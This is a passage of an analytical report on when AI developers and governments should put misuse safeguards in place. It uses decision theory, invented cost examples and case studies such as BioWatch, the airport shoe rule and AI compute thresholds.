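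Thresholds this low are common. Richardson lists studies that put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.02 to 0.05 for fruit growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. People with different ratios should act at different probabilities, so a yes-or-no forecast helps only some of them. In Richardson's example, a five-day forecast of rain was worth up to 40% as much as a perfect one to users with a ratio near 0.3, and nothing to users below 0.2 or above 0.6. A statement such as "AI will not be dangerous in biology before 2030" is similarly useless to a health ministry that would act at a 2% chance of danger.

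The rule also assumes that events forecast at 5% happen about 5% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this and correct their figures. If storms follow only 40% of the forecasts that gave them a 50% chance, Zhu and colleagues would change those forecasts to 40%. Nobody has enough past crossing dates to do the same for AI misuse, and widening the range by the size of past misses is only a rough substitute.

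Anyone who acts at low probabilities will usually have acted for nothing. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, treat the fable as a problem of this kind, in which villagers who run to help lose an hour's work and villagers who stay put may lose sheep. They suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. At the 5% threshold, 19 alarms in 20 are false, so the calculation should include the cost of lost trust. If each false alarm costs another £500,000 in lost trust, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to about 7%.

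### When to be ready

A developer that expects to eventually need a filter must decide when to have it ready. Let *a* be the cost of each month the filter is ready early, *b* the cost of each month it is late, and *t* the month in which it is ready. The developer can find the best *t* by working out how one more month of delay would change the total cost.

- If the danger has not arrived by then, the delay saves *a*.
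- If the danger has arrived, the delay costs *b*.

Write P for the probability that the danger has arrived by month *t*. Delay is worthwhile as long as the average saving, *a* × (1 − P), is larger than the average cost, *b* × P. P rises as the months pass, so at some point the two are equal, and that is the best month:

a × (1 − P) = b × P, which gives P = a / (a + b).

The developer should therefore be ready on the date when the chance that the danger has arrived reaches *a* / (*a* + *b*). The town considering a flood wall, with an early cost of £50,000 a month and a late cost of £400,000, should have its wall by the date when the chance that the river is already dangerous reaches 50/450, or about 11%.

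The newsvendor formula in inventory theory gives the same result. A newsvendor orders newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, and loses money on unsold copies and on missed sales. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) gives the best order as the one for which the probability that demand won't exceed it equals the cost of a missed sale divided by the sum of the two costs. Here the crossing date replaces demand, the readiness date replaces the order, and each month of being early corresponds to one missed sale. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) similarly extends the weather rule from deciding whether to protect to deciding how much protection to buy, and mentions electricity grid operators choosing their reserves as one use.

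A planner can also use the formula to choose which of their three dates to prepare for. The 5th percentile is right if the late cost is 19 times the early cost, since 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. The median is right if the costs are equal, and the 95th percentile is right if the early cost is 19 times the late cost.

### Three invented cases

In the cases below, the crossing date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the stated period. The periods are shorter and neater than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

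| | Crossing date falls within | Late cost ÷ early cost | a / (a + b) | Best readiness date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 12 months | 4 | 20% | Month 2.4 |
| Biology | 60 months | 99 | 1% | Month 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 48 months | 1 | 50% | Month 24 |

On average, the danger arrives in month 6 in cyber, month 24 in persuasion and month 30 in biology. Biology's safeguard still has to be ready first, within about 18 days, because the ratio of the two costs outweighs the difference in speed. A planner who ranked the domains by how fast AI is improving would have put biology last.

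The next table shows the average loss from three readiness dates, counted in months of each domain's early cost.

| | Ready at once | Ready on the best date | Ready on the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 6 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Biology | 30 | 29.7 | 750 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 12 | 12 |

In biology, finding the exact best date to be ready is barely worth the effort, because being ready at once costs only 1% more than being ready on that date. Waiting for the median date costs 25 times as much. In persuasion, by contrast, a developer that rushes doubles its loss.

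The readiness date may also be too soon to meet. If a cyber filter takes four months to build, a developer that starts today will miss the best date, month 2.4. It should start now and may want to hold back wide release until the filter works. The same applies to any biology defence that takes longer than 18 days to build.

### Changing one ratio

If the late cost in biology is 9 times the early cost instead of 99 times, the best date for biology moves from month 0.6 to month 6, and cyber comes first. The two domains tie at a ratio of 24, so biology comes first only if the true ratio is higher. Nobody has measured that ratio.

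The invented cost figures for the filters illustrate how uncertain the ratios are. In cyber, the late cost is £6 million a month and the early cost is roughly £1.5 million for staff, computing and blocked requests, a ratio of about 4. In persuasion, the late cost ranges from £200,000 to £20 million a month. If detecting fake accounts costs £2 million a month, the ratio lies between 0.1 and 10, and the best date ranges from month 44 at the lowest ratio to month 4 at the highest.

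The range is wider still in biology. A virology filter that costs £1.3 million a month for staff and computing and £3.9 million a month in blocked work has an early cost of £5.2 million a month. The table applies the formula to that filter, using the widened range of January 2028, January 2037 and January 2050, with straight lines between the dates.

| Added chance of an epidemic each year without the filter | Late cost a month | a / (a + b) | Best readiness date |
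|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £0.8 million | 86% | Mid-2047 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £8 million | 38% | Late 2034 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £83 million | 6% | Early 2028 |
| 1 in 100 | £833 million | 0.6% | As soon as possible |

The best date varies by about 20 years across the table. But work should start soon whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 (the last two rows), so a planner doesn't need to decide between them. It matters more whether the chance is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The ratio of 99 in the neat example corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 160, which is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert estimate for AI that greatly helps novices. A planner who doubts that AI is close to giving novices that much help should use a lower ratio.

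### Leaks, rising costs and single catastrophes

The late cost is lower when a safeguard stops only part of the harm. If the cyber ratio of 4 assumed a perfect filter, and the real one stops 40% of the harm, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the best date moves from month 2.4 to month 4.6. The remaining 60% is a reason to look for another safeguard, not to deploy this one sooner.

The formula also assumes that each month costs as much as the last. Late costs may instead grow, as attackers learn what a model can do and share their methods. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* covers cases where the costs on both sides rise as a power of the gap. If both rise with the square of the number of months early or late, the best date is month 4 in cyber and month 5.5 in biology, so the ranking flips again. Squaring probably overstates the cost of early defence, since a filter that runs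 for five years costs about five times as much as one that runs for a year. But a developer that expects either cost to grow should redo the calculation.

Another assumption is that the planner commits permanently. If a safeguard is easy to withdraw, starting early costs less than the formula implies.

The hardest assumption to defend in biology is that only averages matter. Richardson's basic rule assumes a risk-neutral user, who cares only about the average expense over many decisions. That suits a council that grits its roads every winter, because its good and bad nights even out, but nothing offsets an epidemic that kills millions. Richardson notes that most users are probably risk-averse, so they would pay for protection at lower probabilities than the ratio gives, as people do when they insure a house.

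A planner can use hypothetical choices to find out how risk-averse a decision-maker is. In Richardson's method, an official would compare the certain cost of a filter with a gamble that usually brings no loss but sometimes brings an epidemic. The threshold for acting is the probability of an epidemic at which the official can't choose between them. The method doesn't need a price for a life, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge their calculations can't provide. But people may find it hard to tell a chance of 1 in 5,000 from a chance of 1 in 50,000, and a small error there has a large effect on the answer.

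### When nobody agrees on the probability

Sometimes the two sides cannot agree even roughly on how likely the danger is. In comments on NIST's draft misuse guideline, GovAI researchers argue that a developer should not decide whether to release a model by comparing an estimated risk with a fixed limit. They want the guideline to also allow other thresholds, including ones based on what a model can do and whether its protections are adequate.

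Decision-makers can reject some options without knowing how likely each future is. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. If a narrow filter catches as many harmful requests as a broad one and costs no more to run, the broad filter is such an option, because it only adds false positives. The hard choices are between options that each do better in some futures.

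For those, planners often turn to minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951. Regret is the difference between the loss from the option chosen and the loss from the option that would have been best in hindsight. Planners list the possible futures, work out the regret of each option in each future, and pick the option whose largest regret is smallest (Anderson and Zachary, 2022, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*). Researchers have proposed the method for problems such as flood defence and waste management. In this invented example, a developer can build a filter now or wait.

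| | Danger comes soon | Danger comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | £100 million (regret £0) | £60 million (regret £60 million) | £60 million |
| Wait | £300 million (regret £200 million) | £0 (regret £0) | £200 million |

The developer should build now, because the worst it can then feel is a regret of £60 million.

A cruder rule, minimax cost, compares the worst loss under each option. The two rules can give different answers when a safeguard prevents little of the damage. Suppose that building now still leaves a loss of £280 million if the danger comes soon. Minimax cost favours building, because its worst loss is £280 million, compared with £300 million for waiting. Minimax regret favours waiting, because the regret from waiting is £20 million and the regret from building is £60 million. Anderson and Zachary prefer regret in cases like this. With minimax cost,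 a disaster that causes heavy losses under every option can determine the choice, even if those losses barely differ. In their simulation with random costs, minimax regret also led to losses about 4% lower on average.

Minimax regret also has problems. With two options and two futures, it gives the same answer as assuming that both futures are equally likely. Someone who puts the chance of early danger at 2% would object to that assumption if it were explicit. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners who avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities may instead choose a few futures just as arbitrarily. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies the same theory to far more capable AI, notes that the theory deals with "known unknowns", so a danger that nobody has listed has no effect on the choice.

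The list of options also matters, including options nobody picks. An example is the leaky filter case with the added option of withdrawing the model from the public.

| | Danger comes soon | Danger comes late | Largest regret without the third option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | £280 million | £60 million | £60 million | £80 million |
| Wait | £300 million | £0 | £20 million | £100 million |
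| Withdraw the model | £200 million | £150 million | – | £150 million |

If the only options are building now and waiting, the developer should wait. Adding withdrawal as a third option means the developer should build now, even though withdrawal ranks worst of the three and nothing else has changed. Anderson and Zachary warn that people with a stake in a decision can exploit this. For example, a firm selling filters would gain by getting a drastic option onto the list.

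People who disagree about a probability can often agree on limits to it, and this seems a better starting point. Anderson and Zachary describe a version that looks for the worst case only among the probabilities people take seriously. In the first table, suppose everyone accepts that the chance of early danger is between 5% and 40%. The worst average regret from waiting is 40% of £200 million, or £80 million. The worst from building is 95% of £60 million, or £57 million, so the developer should build. If everyone accepts an upper limit of 25%, waiting has a worst average regret of £50 million and becomes the better choice. The two sides then only need to argue about whether a chance above about 28% is believable.

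### Does under-preparing cost more?

The best date to be ready by depends on how much more it costs to be late than early. If being late costs twice as much, the best date is the one by which there is a 33% chance that the danger has arrived. If it costs 99 times as much, the best date is the one with a 1% chance, which could be years earlier. People often argue that decision-makers should plan for early danger because being unprepared costs more than being over-prepared, but that claim, if true, only shows that they should be ready before the median date.

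Sarma and colleagues accept the claim for evaluation capacity, meaning the staff and facilities that test what AI systems can do. They recommend that security policy assume the earlier plausible dates, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability costs far more than building evaluation capacity too soon. This is convincing because a testing team does useful work before the danger arrives, such as improving forecasts and finding ordinary faults. Its early cost is therefore low, and the formula puts the best date close to the present.

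The same reasoning doesn't apply to filters, which have a large early cost and produce little of value until the danger arrives. Sarma and colleagues say that acting too soon can lead to rules that cripple the defensive use of AI, and can divert money that could have dealt with present problems. They also warn that the argument from unequal costs, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They suggest looking for measures that do reasonably well in many possible futures.

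With the invented figures, the claim holds in cyber, where the ratio is about 4. The ratio runs from 0.1 to 10 in persuasion and from 0.16 to 160 in biology, so the claim could be false in either. Nobody has published measured early and late costs for the same safeguard in any of the three domains, so the general claim is still a judgement. That judgement is reasonable for biology, because an epidemic cannot be undone, but it depends on the added chance of one being well above 1 in 100,000 a year.

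### Tiny chances of vast harm

The warning about unlimited spending applies to some serious arguments. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, a wider danger than misuse. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. They say experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it is above zero.

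Almost all imaginable disasters have a probability above zero, so a planner who accepts this reasoning without limits would have to fund every safeguard against them.

Whether the sum grows without limit depends on how fast the chance falls as the harm grows. The harm in each row of the table is ten times worse than in the row before. From one row to the next, the yearly chance falls a hundredfold in the thin-tailed case but only fivefold in the fat-tailed case.

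| Damage | Thin tail: yearly chance | Average loss | Fat tail: yearly chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 1 in 100 | £10 million | 1 in 100 | £10 million |
| £10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | £1 million | 1 in 500 | £20 million |
| £100 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | £100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | £40 million |
| £1 trillion | 1 in 100,000,000 | £10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | £80 million |

The thin-tailed losses add up to about £11 million a year, and further rows would change almost nothing. The fat-tailed losses add up to £150 million, and one more row would bring the total to £310 million. The fat-tailed total therefore depends on where the planner stops adding rows, and the worst rows, which people know least about, contribute the most.

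The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known version of this argument in 2009, about climate change. Nobody has observed extreme warming, so scientists must estimate its probability from limited data, and that uncertainty alone can produce a fat tail. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that losses hurt more the closer people are to having nothing. In his model, the amount society should pay to avoid catastrophe then has no upper limit unless someone sets one. He concluded that an ordinary cost–benefit calculation can mislead when its answer depends on where that limit is set, but he did not recommend unlimited spending.

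William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result needs special conditions, including a very fat tail and a near-total loss that counts as infinitely bad. People accept small risks of death whenever they drive, which suggests that they don't treat any loss as infinite. Robert Pindyck objected that if there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. These objections make the expected loss finite, but a planner in biology still has to guess the chance of a very large loss.

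One reply is to count only the harm that a safeguard prevents. With the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in a year, and a cost of £1 trillion, the average loss is £3 billion a year, far more than the £62 million a year that a filter costs. But one company's filter does not prevent all human-caused epidemics, and it has to remove about 2% of the risk to be worthwhile. People can argue about whether it does, for example by asking how many attackers would switch to another model.

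The planner should also compare the filter with other uses of the same money. Suppose the filter removes 3% of the risk, worth £90 million a year, and spending the same amount on checking orders for synthetic DNA would remove 5%, worth £150 million. The filter is better than doing nothing, but choosing it over the checks gives up £60 million a year in benefits. The size of the harm doesn't change which measure is better, because it multiplies the value of both equally.

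Restrictions can also raise the risk of catastrophe, and this is probably the most important limit on the argument for them. A filter that refuses a vaccine researcher may slow the response to the next epidemic, and one that refuses a security team may prolong an attack on a hospital network. Suppose a filter lowers the yearly chance of a £1 trillion epidemic by 5 in 100,000 but, by slowing vaccine work, raises the chance of an equally costly natural epidemic by 2 in 100,000. The net reduction is 3 in 100,000, worth £30 million a year. If the rise were 6 in 100,000, the filter would do more harm than good, even if an epidemic cost £100 trillion.

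Some safeguards are still worth funding after all of this. Suppose one costs £62 million, has few side effects and no cheaper alternative, and removes a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a £1 trillion loss. It prevents £1 billion of average loss, and a sceptic who counts no more than £100 billion of any loss would still value it at £100 million. A safeguard that pays for itself only when the planner counts losses of £10 trillion or more is a much weaker candidate, because its value depends entirely on the part of the tail that nobody can estimate.

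## Making early safeguards reversible

A developer risks much less money on a filter that costs £62 million a year if it can switch the filter off after one year than if it has to pay for ten. The formula for the best readiness date assumes a permanent commitment, so a planner who can withdraw a safeguard cheaply can start before that date.

### How a commitment hardens

Lock-in occurs when an early commitment is hard or impossible to undo after the forecast changes. The most obvious cause is money. An OECD text on cost–benefit analysis describes "dedicated" investments, meaning equipment that its owner can't readily convert to another use, and gives fishing fleets as the usual example. A classifier trained only to detect requests about known viruses is similar, because the developer recovers little of its money if the danger turns out to come from toxins. A team that can investigate any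 suspicious account stays useful whichever domain becomes dangerous first.

Rules become hard to change when lawmakers write a measure into them and the measure becomes outdated. Agencies and vendors can make this worse, because the people who run a programme depend on its budget and usually know more about it than the legislators who would have to end it.

A laboratory that moves to a competitor while a filter is strict may not return when the developer loosens it. Suppose 1,000 laboratories leave, and each gains £2,000 a month less from the competitor's product than it would have from the original. If the filter stays strict for three months, they lose £6 million, plus £2 million for every month they stay away afterwards.

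Publishing a model's weights is the most complete form of lock-in, because a developer cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied. It can lift a restriction in an afternoon, so a developer that is unsure can hold the weights back now and publish them later. Holding back is worth less if another company is about to publish a similar model, and Commey's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber suggests that developers may not have this choice for long.

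### What an open choice is worth

Economists worked out how to value such choices by studying land development. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Claude Henry, who published a similar result that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version in which a tract of land can be preserved or developed in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, and the land's value in the second period is unknown until that period begins.

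To put invented numbers on it, suppose that in the second period a resort would be worth 40, and the wild land either 0 or 100 with equal chances. An owner who has to settle the matter today would keep the land wild, for an average of 50. An owner who can wait and see would build the resort if the wild land proves worthless and keep it wild otherwise, for an average of ½ × 40 + ½ × 100 = 70. The difference of 20 is the option value, which is what it is worth to keep a later choice open until more is known:

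option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the values of the two uses, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, because the owner can always ignore new information. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same quantity in a 1994 book about business investment. In an example like theirs, again with invented numbers, a firm can pay 100 for a factory that earns 10 this year and then either 15 or 5 every year, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate the factory is worth 10 + 10/0.1 = 110 on average, so building today gains 10. A firm that waits a year builds only if earnings rise, gaining 15 + 15/0.1 − 100 = 65. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 32.5 next year, or about 29.5 today. Building today is a mistake even though it is profitable, because it gives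 up an option worth 29.5 − 10 = 19.5. Fisher proves that the two theories describe the same thing.

The option has value only if the owner learns something by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever the owner did. That is true of only part of the misuse problem. Evidence about whether AI helps novices in a laboratory will reach a developer whether or not it has a filter. But a developer can learn how many harmless requests its filter would block only by running the filter on real requests, so it can't learn this by waiting with nothing in place.

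### Sunk money and lasting harm

Acting early and waiting can both have consequences that are hard to reverse, as *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains for environmental policy. Power stations that install pollution-control equipment cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait for more evidence. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, so a government that cuts emissions too late cannot quickly reverse the build-up, which is a reason to act now.

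Pindyck explains each effect by the kind of news that would cause regret. If the harm is lasting, policy today should account for the possibility of learning that the danger is greater than expected, since a government that learns it is smaller can relax its limits. If the spending is lasting, a government should worry about learning that the danger was smaller than it feared. Both effects depend on uncertainty, because a planner who knew the future would make the right choice once and never want to change it.

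Defending against misuse involves sunk costs, including specialised equipment, training staff for a single task and companies' compliance systems. Misuse can also cause lasting harm, such as through an epidemic, the theft of a state secret or the publication of a model's weights. Most cyber damage is partly reversible because victims can rebuild their systems.

Sunk costs can justify a long delay when no catastrophe is in prospect. In a model by Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and society can pay once to stop emissions for good. An ordinary cost–benefit calculation gives the level of harm at which to act. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is the positive solution of

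½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0.

Here r is the discount rate, α is the average yearly growth in the harm, and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year. With r at 4%, no average growth and fluctuations of 20% a year, γ is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice as large as the ordinary calculation requires. With fluctuations of 10%, γ is about 1.4.

Most of the climate studies Pindyck reviewed in 2006 that did not include a catastrophe also found that sunk spending mattered more than lasting pollution. He explains that adopting the policy commits society to lower emissions from then on, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, counts political inflexibility alongside sunk costs, since a policy that politicians cannot easily change can be as hard to undo as money spent on a building.

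Studies that include catastrophes support earlier and stricter emissions limits only if the chance of catastrophe depends strongly on how much greenhouse gas is in the air. In a model by Clarke and Reed that Pindyck describes, a constant chance of catastrophe is a reason to pollute more today, because polluting less doesn't reduce the risk. Similarly, the case for a company's biology filter depends on how much it lowers the chance of an epidemic, which may be very little if attackers can switch to another AI model.

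Expecting better evidence can also justify either more or less caution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that face the same risk from consuming a possibly toxic substance, but only one expects research to reveal how toxic it is. That society can "learn then act", cutting back later if the findings are bad, which favours consuming more now. But its later consumption is also more uncertain because it depends on the findings, which favours caution now.

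The prospect of later research strengthens the case for early prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. In a common family of economic models, a single number *g* sets both. Risk aversion is then proportional to *g* and prudence to *g* + 1, so the condition is *g* + 1 > 2*g*, or *g* below 1. Economists often assume values above 1, for which the prospect of research weakens the case for early prevention. This result covers only the effect of expecting research, so it is not an argument against a safeguard that is already worthwhile on present evidence. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, likewise find that effects of this kind give the general advice to preserve flexibility only a weak economic basis,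 so a planner needs to quantify the case at hand.

### Full build, pilot or wait

Suppose a developer, working in millions of pounds, can build a complete safeguard now for 100. Alternatively it can run a pilot, a small trial version, for 20. The pilot reveals whether the threat is real, which has a probability of one half. If it is, the developer finishes the safeguard for another 90, and suffers harm of *h* while the work is going on. The average cost of the pilot is

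20 + ½ × (90 + h) = 65 + h/2.

That is below 100 when *h* is below 70. The pilot route costs more if the threat is real (110 in total, plus the harm), but saves 80 if it isn't.

The developer could also do nothing until the evidence arrives. Suppose building from scratch would then cost 110, and the gap would last twice as long, causing harm of 2*h*. The average cost of waiting is ½ × (110 + 2*h*) = 55 + *h*.

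| Harm during the pilot's gap (h) | Wait | Pilot | Full build | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 70 | 100 | Wait |
| 40 | 95 | 85 | 100 | Pilot |
| 70 | 125 | 100 | 100 | Pilot or full build |
| 100 | 155 | 115 | 100 | Full build |

Waiting is cheapest when *h* is below 20, a pilot when it is between 20 and 70, and a full build when it is above 70. If finishing the safeguard takes six months, the invented six-month losses from earlier can serve as *h*. The cyber loss of £36 million favours a pilot. In biology, an added epidemic risk of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a loss of £50 million, which also favours a pilot, while a risk of 1 in 1,000 gives £500 million, which favours a full build. The persuasion losses range from £1.2 million to £120 million, so any of the three choices could be cheapest.

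*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses the same three choices for firms deciding whether to adopt AI. In its model, which comes from a venture capital firm and uses no data from real deployments, a pilot beats waiting exactly when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The safeguard example follows the same logic. The pilot saves 20 + *h* if the threat is real, or half that on average, which exceeds its cost of 20 when *h* is above 20.

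However, a pilot can miss a real threat. Suppose *h* is 40, but the pilot misses a real threat one time in five, and the developer then leaves a gap that causes harm of 300. The average cost rises to 20 + ½ × (0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 300) = 102, and the full build becomes the better choice. Such misses are a serious possibility in biology, where the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a threat.

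The pilot is less attractive if the developer can reuse part of the full build. If equipment and staff worth 40 could move to other work when the threat turns out not to be real, the average cost of the full build falls from 100 to 80, and the pilot is the better choice only when *h* is below 30.

### BioWatch: twenty-two years of air samples

BioWatch, an early US safeguard against biological attack, has run long enough for auditors to examine it repeatedly. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. The president announced BioWatch in January 2003, and within 80 days the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had placed air samplers in 20 metropolitan areas by adapting technology already used for other air monitoring. DHS expanded the network to more than 30 areas in 2005. These details come from *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the Government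 Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

By 2015 BioWatch had about 600 samplers and cost nearly $87 million a year. Staff collect the filters by hand, and laboratories test them for the DNA of five biological agents, so a result can take 12 to 36 hours. From 2003 to 2014 the system produced 149 alerts, and officials linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Some alerts came from microbes that live naturally in parts of the United States.

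False alarms alone don't make the system a failure. The auditors were more concerned that DHS could not show that the samplers would detect an attack. Officials said the samplers would detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but the department had never specified how well they had to perform to do this, so it could not interpret its own tests. Nobody can test detection directly, because that would mean releasing live pathogens over a city.

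Whether the network is worth keeping depends partly on the missing figure, the share of attacks it would detect. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion in damage and a warning would halve that, saving $5 billion. A network that detects every attack is worth $87 million a year if the yearly chance of attack is above 1.7%. If it detects only half of attacks, that chance must be above 3.5%.

DHS began developing the planned replacement, an automatic detector known as Gen-3, in 2003 and tested candidates in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 GAO reported that about $5.7 billion of Gen-3's estimated $5.8 billion lifetime cost was still unspent. DHS cancelled the project in April 2014, after difficulties in testing and an analysis that it read as showing too little benefit for the cost. It could cancel because it had tested the detectors before any bulk purchase, whereas it had bought the original samplers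 before testing them.

Cancelling Gen-3 left the old network in place, and GAO noted that its laboratory equipment would soon need replacing. GAO's *Biodefense* explains that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can set off the sensors in a later replacement project, and that the software meant to filter out such alarms had never been used for biological detection in a city. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department then paused the project. According to DHS's *BioWatch* (2025), the original programme still operates every day in more than 30 metropolitan areas, and DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered another $10 million in grants.

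BioWatch shows that a safeguard built in a hurry can run for over two decades without anyone establishing that it works. This does not mean the money was wasted, because no large airborne attack has tested the samplers, and the programme's training and drills may help cities in other emergencies. Its survival also does not prove that officials and contractors protected it out of self-interest, since the threat remained and each attempt to replace it failed.

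### Shoes and computing power

Even a rule with almost no sunk cost can last for a long time. In December 2001 a passenger tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to the United States. The Transportation Security Administration made nearly all passengers take off their shoes at American airports from August 2006 until July 2025, when DHS ended the rule, citing better screening technology. Officials could have dropped it at any time with an announcement.

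The shoe rule probably lasted almost 19 years partly because officials feared blame. An official who lifted it would have been blamed for the next shoe bomb and got little credit for shorter queues. The agency may also have been waiting for better scanners. The dates alone are not enough to separate these explanations, or to establish whether the rule prevented any attacks. The case does show how a small burden adds up. If 500 million passengers a year each lost 20 seconds, and their time was worth £15 an hour, the rule cost them about £42 million a year, or £800 million over its lifetime. The agency eased the rule in stages, and from 2011 vetted travellers in its PreCheck scheme could keep their shoes on, much as trusted access exempts vetted users from a filter.

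AI laws often treat the computing power used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

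A computing threshold soon becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also cross the threshold with models that are no longer unusual. The same threshold can therefore lead to too little preparation for some models and too much for others.

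EU lawmakers let the European Commission change the threshold without new legislation and designate models that fall below it, but officials still have to use these powers in time. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so it gives little evidence about how well a threshold ages. It does show that a fixed number in an official rule may not last.

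### Building in a way out

The simplest way for planners to reduce lock-in is to give a safeguard an expiry date. If the shoe rule had lapsed every three years unless the agency renewed it, officials would have had to defend it six times before 2025. The date should fall soon after useful evidence is due, and the rule should state what evidence would justify renewal. BioWatch could have started with permission to run for three years, renewable only if DHS could say what size of attack the samplers would detect. An expiry date is riskier where a lapse could be catastrophic, so limits on the most dangerous virology should by default stay in place until someone shows they are unnecessary.

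Adjustable filters let a developer correct a mistake without rebuilding the model, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the broad biology filter on Fable 5. Removing data before training, as Moonshot did, is much harder to adjust afterwards, but it still works as a safeguard when the model's weights are published.

Tewari's model represents this sort of flexibility as ρ, the share of later progress that a firm's system can absorb. If the technology stands at *m* when the firm commits and later reaches *M*, the firm ends up with *m* + ρ × (*M* − *m*). If detection methods improve from 10 to 20, a developer whose filter can absorb four-fifths of the improvement reaches 18, while one whose filter can absorb only a fifth reaches only 12. Faster expected progress can make it more sensible to delay a full commitment when ρ is low, but there is less reason to wait when ρ is high.

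A pilot filter can flag requests without blocking them. Reviewers then count how many flagged requests were harmless and how many known attacks the filter missed. Users lose only some privacy, because reviewers read part of what they wrote. The developer should write down in advance which result would lead to a full build and which would end the project. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on it may treat any result as a reason to continue.

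Contracts for surge capacity suit work that needs many people only after a crisis begins, such as investigating accounts or helping hospitals install patches. Suppose a permanent team would cost £5 million a month, while a contractor would charge £500,000 a month to stand by and a further £8 million for each month of work. Over two years, the team would cost £120 million and the contract £12 million plus £8 million for each month used, so the contract is cheaper if the buyer expects to use it for fewer than about 13 months. Contractors may be overstretched in a widespread attack, when every customer calls at once, so buyers need to check that the same people have not been promised to someone else. Some skills are also too scarce to hire at short notice, such as experience with dangerous viruses.

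### Safeguards that are too easy to drop

If an owner can easily remove a safeguard, they may do so when it becomes inconvenient, even if the danger is real. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that a rewritten policy had dropped the pledge. Under the new terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

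Anthropic could withdraw its pledge on its own, and it did so when competition made the pledge harder to keep, which is also when it would have mattered most. But the change doesn't show that Anthropic stopped taking precautions, since it was holding back wide access to Mythos at the time. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind less careful rivals without making anyone safer, which was a weakness of the pledge from the beginning.

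Making every safeguard permanent would be an expensive answer. To compare the two risks, take the reusable full build from the earlier example, with an average cost of 80, and a rigid version that costs 100. Suppose that if the threat is real, there is a probability *q* that commercial pressure leads the developer to drop the flexible version, which causes harm of 200. Its average cost becomes

80 + ½ × q × 200 = 80 + 100q.

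The flexible version is still the better choice if *q* is below 20%. If dropping it would cause harm of 10,000, as a failure in biology might, the limit falls to 0.4%, and few people would trust any company's willpower to keep *q* that low.

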